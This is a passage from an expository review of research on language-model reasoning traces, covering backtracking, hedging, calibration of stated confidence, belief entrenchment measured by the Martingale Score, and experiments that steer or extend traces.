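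The last-twentieth figures are harder to explain by length, since they are rates per line at the same relative position. But right and wrong traces usually end in different kinds of text. A model that has settled on an answer uses its last lines to confirm it and write it up, while a wrong trace that hit the output limit would end in unfinished search. Hassid and colleagues control for length more directly by comparing traces of similar length, although their keyword counts are cruder. In their comparison, correct traces also had fewer backtracks, except for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

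All the figures in the table also pool problems of different difficulty. Qwen3-8B will produce most of its wrong traces on the hardest AIME problems, so the columns partly compare hard problems with easy ones. With 100 traces per problem, the data are well suited to comparing correct and wrong traces on the same problem. The paper refers readers to its appendix for breakdowns by problem, but the appendix doesn't contain them.

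A filter that discards suspicious traces using only burst features provides some indirect evidence. It raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.8% on AIME 2024 and from 64.5% to 68.0% on AIME 2025. These figures appear to be averages that weight every problem equally, because a very strict length limit scores exactly 10.0% and 6.7%, which would be three and two problems out of 30. If so, the filter couldn't gain accuracy by discarding the hard problems, and burst features must help somewhat to distinguish right traces from wrong ones on the same problem. However, discarding traces longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy further, to 80.6% and 71.7%, while removing fewer traces. A filter that only counted moderate backtracks, ignoring how they clustered, also did slightly better than the burst filter.

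Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that burst features improve a statistical model that includes simpler measures of the amount of backtracking. The improvement is largest when they use the first 5,000 words of each trace, with p-values below one in ten million. But a standard test of this kind assumes that the traces are independent, which isn't true of 100 traces of the same problem. The evidence that clustering matters beyond the amount of revision is therefore suggestive at best.

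### Early failures and late ones

Feng and colleagues found little or no correlation between correctness and the depth of the first failed step. They infer that the presence and extent of failed attempts matter, rather than when they occur. This seems to conflict with Rezazadeh and Davoodi, who emphasize late revision.

They don't, mainly because depth in the graph measures a step's distance from the problem statement, not its position in the text. In the seating example, step 5 comes fifth in the trace but is only one edge away from the problem statement, because the model had started over. If that second attempt had also failed, its first step would have had the same depth as the first step of the original attempt. A model could write 10,000 words, start over and fail again, and the new failure would still be shallow in the graph.

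The studies also examined different backtracks. Feng and colleagues tested the first failure, whereas the other study's strongest result concerns backtracks still occurring at the end of the trace. Two traces can first fail at the same depth even if the model recovers at once in one and fails repeatedly in the other until it has no approaches left to try. The second trace would have a higher failed-step fraction and more late backtracks, so the results of both studies suggest that its answer is likely to be wrong.

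The first backtrack can come earlier or later in correct traces than in wrong ones, depending on how its position is measured. On AIME 2024, the first moderate backtrack comes about 1,000 words earlier in correct traces, but it comes later as a share of the median trace length, at about 35% compared with 20% in wrong traces. Anyone who treats an early backtrack as a sign of healthy correction has to choose between these measures.

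The evidence does not consistently support the general claim that late revision is bad. Feng and colleagues also measured the median position of review within each trace, holding the question fixed, and found no consistent relation to accuracy across models. The position seemed to reflect each model's style instead. Their review label includes confirmatory checks, which correct traces often contain near the end, so these checks could mask a pattern of late, unproductive revision in incorrect traces. Measuring the position of failed steps alone, in words and within each question, would settle the matter.

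*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) examined another quantity, the position of the first actual error. It extracted individual claims from traces on 21 kinds of logic puzzle and used a program to check them against the puzzle. When the reasoning was more concentrated on the claims that made up the solution, more of the claims were true and the first false one lay deeper in the graph. But a model can succeed without concentrated reasoning. Qwen3 235B solved one puzzle twice, once by a focused route and once after spreading its reasoning over many claims that the solution never used.

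## Hedging and stated doubt

A reasoning trace can express doubt about a step by hedging it without retracting it. Hedges are easy to count, and traces with more of them tend to end in wrong answers, though this doesn't make hedging a fault.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its reasoning is solid on 70 of the questions, and 68 of those answers are right. It is partly guessing on the other 30, and 12 of those are right. The model could word the same 100 answers in different ways.

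| Wording | Accuracy of hedged answers | Accuracy of plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges only the 30 partial guesses | 40% | 97% |
| Hedges every answer | 80% | – |
| Hedges no answer | – | 80% |

Only the wording in the top row helps a reader decide which answers to check. It is also the one that makes hedged answers look bad, with a lift of −57 points. An honest hedge marks an answer as more likely to be wrong, so the lower accuracy of hedged traces is no argument against hedging. Deleting the hedges would hide where 18 of the 20 errors are without correcting any of them. A model that writes "maybe" at every step gives the reader no information about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

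A model can also state its confidence as a number, which is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the model wrote "80%" after all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. If it wrote "97%" after the solid answers and "40%" after the guesses, it would be just as well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.875. Whether a model conveys its confidence in words, as when it hedges, or in numbers, it is calibrated only if that confidence matches how often it is right.

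### Hedging words in traces

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) measured the share of sentences containing a hedge in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 OmniMath problems, but only about 9% of 2,088 expert-level questions in many subjects from Humanity's Last Exam.

Hedging correlated weakly with lower accuracy. On OmniMath the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 10% of sentences in the median trace contained a hedge on OmniMath, compared with 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. Each model answered each question once, so these correlations can't separate doubt about a hard question from doubt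 about a failing attempt. The list of hedges also included words like "should", "would" and "often", which may not express doubt in a mathematical trace.

Some single words were stronger signs of a wrong answer. On OmniMath, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 30% of the traces that contained "guess" and 37% of those that contained "stuck", compared with 72.5% overall. For Claude, the figures were about 55% and 54%, compared with 69.1% overall. No word was as reliable a sign of a right answer.

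Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then tried a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most associated with errors. The correlation between the rule's predictions and correctness was 0.305 on OmniMath and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. For a cut-off on the models' stated confidence, the correlations were only 0.065 and 0.085.

The rule may be detecting more than doubt, however. A long trace is more likely to contain any given word, so the rule partly measures length. The team also trained a classifier on a longer list of 25 words, which includes "positions", "combination" and "constraints". These words suggest problems about counting arrangements. Among the branches of mathematics in the set, both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which covers such problems.

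Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, generated 100 responses per question from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compared right and wrong responses to the same question. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" were more frequent in wrong responses, even relative to length, and so were "thinking markers" such as "wait" and "alternatively". Differences in question difficulty therefore can't fully explain this pattern.

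Dividing the number of hedges by trace length doesn't fully remove the effect of length, though. Suppose every trace contains 10 hedges per 1,000 words of search, then ends with a 500-word write-up that has none. A correct trace with 1,000 words of search has 6.7 hedges per 1,000 words overall, while an incorrect trace with 4,000 words of search has 8.9. The rates differ only because the write-up is a smaller share of the longer trace. This would fit Althoubi's finding that a count of hedges lost its predictive power once he removed the part that length could explain.

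The team also trained a classifier on the marker counts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These scores mean little without the share of each model's responses that were right, because a classifier that labelled every response right would score 0.75 if that share were 60% and 0.86 if it were 76%.

Nyandwi and colleagues, by contrast, found that hedged and unhedged traces on the same question were almost equally accurate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. They recorded whether a trace acknowledged uncertainty at all, not how often it did so. Both results can be true if most traces contain some doubt and the wrong ones contain more of it.

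*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation* (Wang, 2026) controls for length more directly. It reanalyzes published traces from open-weight reasoning models, comparing right and wrong traces while adjusting for length, puzzle and model. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about abstract patterns in grids, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedge markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. On Cortes, a set of questions about relations between items, the difference was not significant.

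The estimated difference on Cortes was 0.82 markers, larger than on H-ARC, but each model made only five to eight errors. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.82 fewer markers to 2.45 more, so the result is not evidence that the link is absent there. The H-ARC result is limited because the marker list includes the reflection tokens "wait", "actually" and "hmm" as well as hedges. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not between several traces from one model.

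None of these counts distinguishes doubts that the model later checks from doubts that it never checks. *SELFDOUBT* tries to do this by scoring each trace on its ratio of hedging words to verification words. It builds a separate word list for each model, because models use different words to express doubt and a fixed list would miss some of them.

### Hedges in explanations and final answers

Similar patterns appear in short explanations that models write for the user. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons and briefly justify each label. Across 30,300 labels, tentative words such as "might" and words such as "think" and "realize" were more common in the justifications of wrong labels. Contrast words such as "but" and "however" were about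 equally common, at 1.63 per 100 words for right labels and 1.74 for wrong ones.

Word counts don't separate a model's own doubt from doubt it is describing. In one example, which the team presents as a model revealing its uncertainty, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a student's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". That "might" is part of the classroom discussion, not the model's judgement about the label. "Think" is ambiguous in the same way, because the task is partly about teachers asking students what they think. Some of the association may therefore reflect which remarks are hard to label.

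Hedges in final answers matter most to users who can't see the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key reference removed. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two human raters coded the answers for hedges.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging still predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56, because hedges were rare. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so checking only the hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

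The models' answers also rarely included a warning that they were based on a guess about what the question meant. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. Removing the reference raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge did not differ significantly between incomplete questions (27.3%) and complete ones (22.3%).

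The title *Wrong with Confidence* is stronger than these figures support. "Unhedged" includes plain statements and even answers with words such as "likely", and only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive language such as "definitely". Sadi and colleagues switched reasoning off for two models and set it to the lowest level for the other three, so the results may not hold for answers that follow a long trace.

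### Whether the wording matches measured confidence

A hedge can be honest even if the answer turns out to be right, as long as the model was unsure when it wrote it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this step by step. For each step of a trace, they compared its decisiveness D, meaning how firmly the text reads to a judge model, with an estimate C of the model's internal confidence. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score for the step is

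F = 1 − |D − C|.

Nobody can observe C directly, so the team estimated it in three ways. One used the model's token probabilities, and another combined these with its internal activations. The third restarted the model ten times from the same point and measured how often it wrote something consistent with the original step.

For the two main models, a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, scores averaged 0.66 to 0.78 depending on the estimate. A model can score this high even if its wording doesn't track its confidence at all. For example, if its confidence on three steps is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it writes all three with a decisiveness of 0.7, it scores 0.87. If its decisiveness is instead 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it scores only 0.70, although its wording follows its confidence perfectly.

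Across steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, 0.21 when the estimate also used activations, and 0.16 when it came from restarts. The wording of a trace therefore carries some information about the model's confidence, but how much depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Gani and colleagues also compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the averages on SuperGPQA.

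| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence (with activations) | Confidence (token probabilities only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on traces | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on traces | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

The team concludes that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less confident internally. This holds for Llama, but Qwen's confidence, measured from token probabilities, also fell, though by much less than its decisiveness. Models can evidently learn hesitant language as a style from the traces they imitate, so a model that hedges more than another isn't necessarily less sure. Prompting reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully barely changed the scores.

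A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely resampled answers contradicted it, then averaged that confidence over the sentences containing each marker.

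A marker's average confidence predicted its confidence in new sentences from the same task with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other tasks, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation of markers between tasks was 0.88 when plain sentences were counted as a marker, but only 0.27 when they were excluded. Most other models also showed a clear drop. For many models, then, a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from which hedge it is. This evidence comes from short answers written under an instruction to use at most one marker per sentence, so hedging in reasoning traces could behave differently.

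A model whose wording perfectly matched its internal confidence could still be poorly calibrated, because it could be confident in wrong answers.

### Confidence stated as a number

Researchers can check numerical statements directly against accuracy. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked eight models to give a confidence score with each answer. They sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

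ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Zero is perfect. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 |
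| SuperGPQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 0.427 | 0.645 |
| SuperGPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.3% | 0.160 | 0.657 |

On SuperGPQA, the reasoning model's calibration error was less than half the chat model's, but its AUROC was almost the same. Its confidence scores were closer to its actual accuracy but hardly more useful for identifying wrong answers.

A model can also become better calibrated without stating lower confidence. If both models were overconfident in every band on AIME, calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy, which would put average stated confidence at about 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model would then be better calibrated mainly because it was right more often. Its higher AUROC on AIME is a separate improvement, which a rise in accuracy alone would not produce.

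On factual questions, reasoning training seems to have largely removed one useful way of expressing doubt, which is declining to answer. Across two question sets, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times, while the distilled reasoning model built on the same base declined only 76 times. Of the extra questions it attempted, the reasoning model got 3.7% right. Its calibration error on them was 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 75%.

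These AUROCs are hard to reconcile with Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is almost useless. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. If a model states 95% confidence in every right answer and 85% in every wrong one, the AUROC is 1, but a cut-off at 50% would accept every answer. Stated confidence can rank answers well even when the numbers are far too high, but anyone using it has to find the right cut-off for each model and task.

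### How readers respond to hedges

Sincere hedges can still do harm if they are poorly placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affected people's acceptance of an AI system's contributions, or "turns", in a joint task. When all the incorrect turns and no others were hedged, acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly.

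The researchers also placed hedges according to the system's own measured uncertainty, and 69% of the hedges were on wrong turns. Acceptance of hedged turns fell from 57% to 41% when the turn was wrong, but from 87% to 49% when it was right. Acceptance of unhedged wrong turns rose from 56% to 62%. The overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so these figures are only suggestive. But a rise for unhedged errors would make sense, since people who see a system hedge some turns may assume that the others are correct.

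## Objections and one-sided reasoning

A trace with no objections can be a sound proof or a one-sided argument. To prove that two odd numbers have an even sum, a model can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, add them to get 2(a + b + 1), and stop. If every step is valid, no further consideration can overturn the result, and an objection would only add length. But a model could give five true reasons to expect a government to fall within a year and still be badly wrong, because it left out the reasons to expect the government to survive.

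In mathematics, steady traces are usually more likely to reach correct answers. Feng and colleagues found that traces with a smaller share of failed steps were more often correct, and Nyandwi and colleagues found almost no gain from considering several possibilities. Open questions often have no answer to grade a trace against, so researchers have instead studied how a model's beliefs change as it reasons.

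### The Martingale Score

A rational reasoner can't predict which way further thought will move its belief. If it expects another page of reasoning to take it from 60% to 70%, it already has grounds for saying 70%. In probability theory, a quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. In symbols,

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p,

where b is the starting belief, expressed as the probability that the answer is yes, and Δb is the change in that belief.

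He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to detect belief entrenchment, a tendency of reasoning to strengthen whatever the model believed at the start. They collect starting beliefs and changes over many questions and fit a straight line, Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε. The estimated slope is the score:

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)².

The score is positive when high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which is entrenchment, and negative when beliefs tend to move back toward the middle. A rational reasoner has an expected score of zero. The table shows invented results for two models that start with the same four forecasts.

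| Starting belief | Model A: final belief | Model A: change | Model B: final belief | Model B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero for both models. The denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. For model A, the numerator is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07, so M = 0.35. For model B, it is −0.03 + 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0, so M = 0. The average size of the changes is larger for model B, but its starting beliefs don't predict the direction of the change.

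A score of zero doesn't guarantee rational reasoning. A model that raised every forecast by 10 points would score zero, because a constant shift doesn't change the slope. Good reasoning can also produce a positive score by raising forecasts that started out too cautious, as when events the model first rates at 70% happen 90% of the time. The score therefore needs checking against accuracy.

### Entrenchment in forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

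The team tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three tasks. The first was forecasting, with questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was answering questions of opinion from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. The third was deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. The team gave them no special instructions, told them to consider that they might be wrong, or told them to argue only for their existing belief.

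Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The table averages the published scores over the six models and three prompts.

| Questions | Step by step | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.037 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | +0.102 | +0.072 |
| Paper review | +0.057 | +0.143 |

These numbers look small because they are per reasoning step. If a slope of 0.037 applied at each of ten steps, a belief's distance from the average would grow by about 44%.

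Debate, which forces objections into the text, seems to remove entrenchment in forecasting. None of the 18 debate scores for forecasting differed significantly from zero, although the estimates were so noisy that even −0.093 was not significant. In paper review, however, debate scores were higher than step-by-step scores. Asking a model to doubt itself had little effect. The average size of the score was 0.072 with the critical prompt and 0.075 with no prompt.

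All three negative step-by-step scores came from paper review under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. Entrenchment should have been greatest there, so either the prompt or the score didn't work as intended on that task. The paper reports an average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper review, which matches the published scores only if the minus signs are dropped.

DeepSeek-R1, the only model of the six trained to write long traces, was the least entrenched. On ChangeMyView it scored about 0.05 under every prompt, while the others ranged from 0.066 to 0.146. This result is encouraging for reasoning training, but it comes from one model, and He, Shirado and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically.

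The belief measurements are a weakness. GPT-4o read the steps of each trace and gave a probability for each one. The instructions asked for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how convincing the text was to GPT-4o rather than what the reasoning model believed. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, though it was told to use only those up to the current one. If later steps influenced its estimate of the starting belief, that alone could create a positive score. For model B in the example, moving each starting belief a fifth of the way toward the final one raises the score from 0 to +0.03. Other judge models and two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but raters doing the same task could share this bias.

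### The link with accuracy

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, so the team could compare entrenchment with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. Setups with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. Entrenchment could cause this difference. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each event in a group, and 60% of them happen. Its Brier score on them is 0.25. If further reasoning raises its forecasts to 90% without adding any information, the score worsens to 0.33.

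The association persisted in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. The paper also claims to have shown causation, but no experiment changed entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. A prompt that forbids mentioning the opposite view could hurt forecasts in several ways. In paper review, the team found no link between entrenchment and accuracy, and suggested that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly toward the truth on average, so a somewhat entrenched trace can still be better than no reasoning.

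The score doesn't help a reader judge a single trace, because it is a slope across many questions and one trace contributes only one starting belief and one change. If a model's confidence rises from 80% to 95% in one trace, the model may have ignored the other side, or it may have found a good reason to be more confident. Researchers can use the score to compare models, prompts and methods of reasoning, but not to pick the best of 20 traces on the same question.

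### When new evidence arrives

In these tests, models mostly reasoned from information they already had. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that kept receiving new data. Over ten rounds, five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in chemistry, materials science and protein design, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model read each trace and estimated how likely the tested model thought it was that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

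They first corrected the Martingale Score for errors in measuring belief. If the judge overestimates a starting belief by chance, the next accurate reading will look like a fall. A perfectly rational agent then gets a negative score of about

−(error variance) / (belief variance + error variance),

if the errors are independent. With true beliefs that have a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors of 0.1, that is −0.2. This bias lowers scores, so it can't explain the positive ones in the earlier study and may have hidden some entrenchment.

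Even after the correction, all five models had negative scores. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to data rather than clinging to their existing beliefs. The contrast with the earlier study is suggestive, but the two studies used different models, tasks and methods of measuring beliefs.

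Mentioning alternatives in a trace doesn't always lead a model to try them. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of traces, but the strength of the intention they expressed did not correlate with how unusual their chosen experiments were or how far those were from earlier ones. They kept choosing options close to those already in the prompt. Telling them to explore changed none of the measures. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped, as did removing the list of past results from the prompt.

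A more controlled test uses invented facts. In *DERELAB* (2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino gave models general rules about made-up things, then added facts that supported a conclusion or defeated it. After each fact, the model said whether the conclusion held and whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. Such conclusions are called defeasible, because new information can overturn them in a way that it can't overturn a proof. The measure of bias is

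gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on defeating facts,

counted only where the model had previously answered yes.

Qwen3-32B's gap on problems about general rules with exceptions was 0.67 with its reasoning mode off and 0.01 with it on. On problems about categories and subcategories, turning reasoning on reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.07. This is direct evidence that writing a trace can make a model more likely to revise its conclusions.

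It didn't work for every reasoning model. GPT-5-mini also had a gap of 0.67 on the rules with exceptions. It labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. A model can therefore recognize an objection and leave its answer unchanged, so counting objections in a trace could badly overstate how much they affect the answer.

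Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but a tendency to stick with the same answer would produce it too. A model that always answered yes would get every supporting fact right and every defeating fact wrong, for a gap of 1, without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. GPT-5.1's gap was close to that, at 0.94.

### Traces that argue with themselves

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do well partly because their traces resemble a conversation between people who disagree. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four behaviours in traces on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects:

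- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting to another perspective
- conflict between perspectives, as in "No, actually..."
- reconciling conflicting views

Conflict is the closest of these to an objection, but its definition also includes ordinary corrections such as "Wait, that can't be right", so it overlaps heavily with backtracking. Agreement with a human rater was highest for conflict, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and lowest for questions and answers, at 0.63.

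With the problem and trace length held fixed, DeepSeek-R1's traces showed shifts of perspective 21 percentage points more often than those of DeepSeek-V3, the related chat model. QwQ-32B's traces showed shifts 38 points more often, and conflicts 29 points more often, than those of its chat counterpart. All these behaviours were more common on harder problems.

The team then estimated that these behaviours and related social ones, such as agreeing and disagreeing, account for a little over 20% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage. That figure includes an indirect effect through checking, backtracking and similar strategies. The estimate assumes that nothing else about the models drives both the behaviours and the accuracy, which is hard to defend because reasoning training changes a great deal at once. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show that, on the same problem,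 a DeepSeek-R1 trace with a conflict is more likely to be right than one without.

Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a steering experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, and chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They added this feature to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

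| | Feature subtracted | No change | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Conflicts per trace, relative to no change | −1.3 | – | +1.1 |
| Perspective shifts per trace, relative to no change | −1.0 | – | +1.2 |
| Checks per trace, relative to no change | −2.3 | – | +5.8 |

The conflict and perspective figures also control for trace length. To test whether any disturbance would help, the team steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones. The conversational features did better by only 4 points on average, so most of the gain is specific to the surprise feature rather than to conversational style in general.

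Conflict doesn't look like the main cause either. Adding the feature raised accuracy by 28 points and subtracting it lowered accuracy by only 3, even though subtracting it removed slightly more conflicts than adding it created. The number of checks follows accuracy more closely. Countdown also favours this kind of intervention, because the model can check any attempt with one line of arithmetic and try again. On a question about next year's election, the model could express surprise and try another answer, but that wouldn't show which answer was right.

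In a separate experiment, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown with rewards only for correct answers and format. Conflicts and self-questioning became more common over training. Perspective shifts rose until about step 160, then declined as the model found answers with fewer of them. A better model may therefore need to consider fewer alternatives, even on a task where trying them helps.

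### Choosing between rival explanations

Abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, is a harder test of one-sidedness because an explanation can fit the evidence and still be worse than its rival. In an example from *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model has to decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny.

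One model chose the star after writing that the fountain's water acts as a mirror, that Brad saw a shooting star reflected in it, and that he left happy after such a rare sight. The trace is short, never considers the penny, and contains no backtracking, hedging or abandoned branches. It would look good by most of the measures that work in mathematics.

That model had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. To see how such training affects traces, the team had a judge model score traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before and after the training. The scores are averages over ten question sets not used in training.

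| Judge's average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct explanations considered | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Rival explanations ruled out | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Share of the evidence explained | 33.1% | 39.1% |
| Reasoning from evidence to explanation (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Average accuracy on 11 new tasks rose by 3.8 points. The model considered slightly fewer explanations but ruled out more of them, so eliminating a rival may matter more than mentioning one. However, the score in the last row was already close to 0, and training for correct answers lowered it slightly. A score of 0 means that the trace assumes an explanation and then fits the evidence to it, as in the shooting-star example. Adding rewards for explaining the evidence and for reasoning from evidence to explanation raised accuracy and every score in the table.

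These are averages for one small model before and after training, so they don't show which of its traces were right. Most of the tasks also have a fixed set of answers, and Salimi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains extend to explanations the model has to think of for itself.

### Questions with no quick check

The results from mathematics apply only partly to open questions, because most of the useful signals in mathematics, such as abandoned branches and extra length, appear when the model has difficulty. A one-sided argument about an open question may never reach a contradiction. Leaving out objections and contrary evidence can make the argument wrong while also keeping it short and steady.

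The same feature can also mean different things on different tasks. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) labelled each step of a trace with one of the six kinds of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use. On mathematics, the most common kind of step was applying a procedure. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, models spent more of the trace analysing and interpreting, and they evaluated earlier because evaluation is part of the task, not just a final check.

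In mathematics, moving from applying a procedure to evaluating the result was associated with correct answers, while moving back and forth between analysis and evaluation was associated with wrong ones. Combining these features with length gave an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.613 for length alone, but the share of traces classified correctly rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested the link with correctness only on mathematics. When the task is to judge an argument, a good trace may alternate between analyzing the argument and evaluating its parts.

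None of these studies compares several traces by one model on the same open question to see whether those that raise objections do better. Forecasting questions that have since been resolved would make this possible, but the results would have to be averaged over hundreds of questions, far more than in mathematics, to separate good reasoning from luck. All the traces on one question are scored against the same outcome, so if an unlikely event happens, the traces that carelessly predicted it will score better than those that weighed both sides.

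## Experiments that add, remove or edit revisions

Errors prompt backtracking, so backtracking can be associated with wrong answers even when it helps. Researchers can't separate its effect from that of the errors by comparing traces alone, so they have also altered traces and measured how the answers change.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got opposite results from selecting traces by length and from forcing them to be longer, using one model and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. When they kept sampling until every trace fell under a length limit, accuracy tended to fall as they raised the limit. When they forced the model to continue after it tried to stop, accuracy rose. They suggest that in short traces the model tends to be on the right track from the start, while in long ones it makes mistakes and then questions them. On one problem they inspected, the shorter sample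 went directly to the correct approach and the longer one backtracked a lot.

### Appending "wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues built s1-32B by fine-tuning a chat model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker before it answers. The researchers blocked that marker and inserted "Wait", which forced the model to keep reasoning. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

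Controlling the trace in this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains were 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on MATH-500. On AIME, the benefit levelled off by the sixth addition, and adding the word too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

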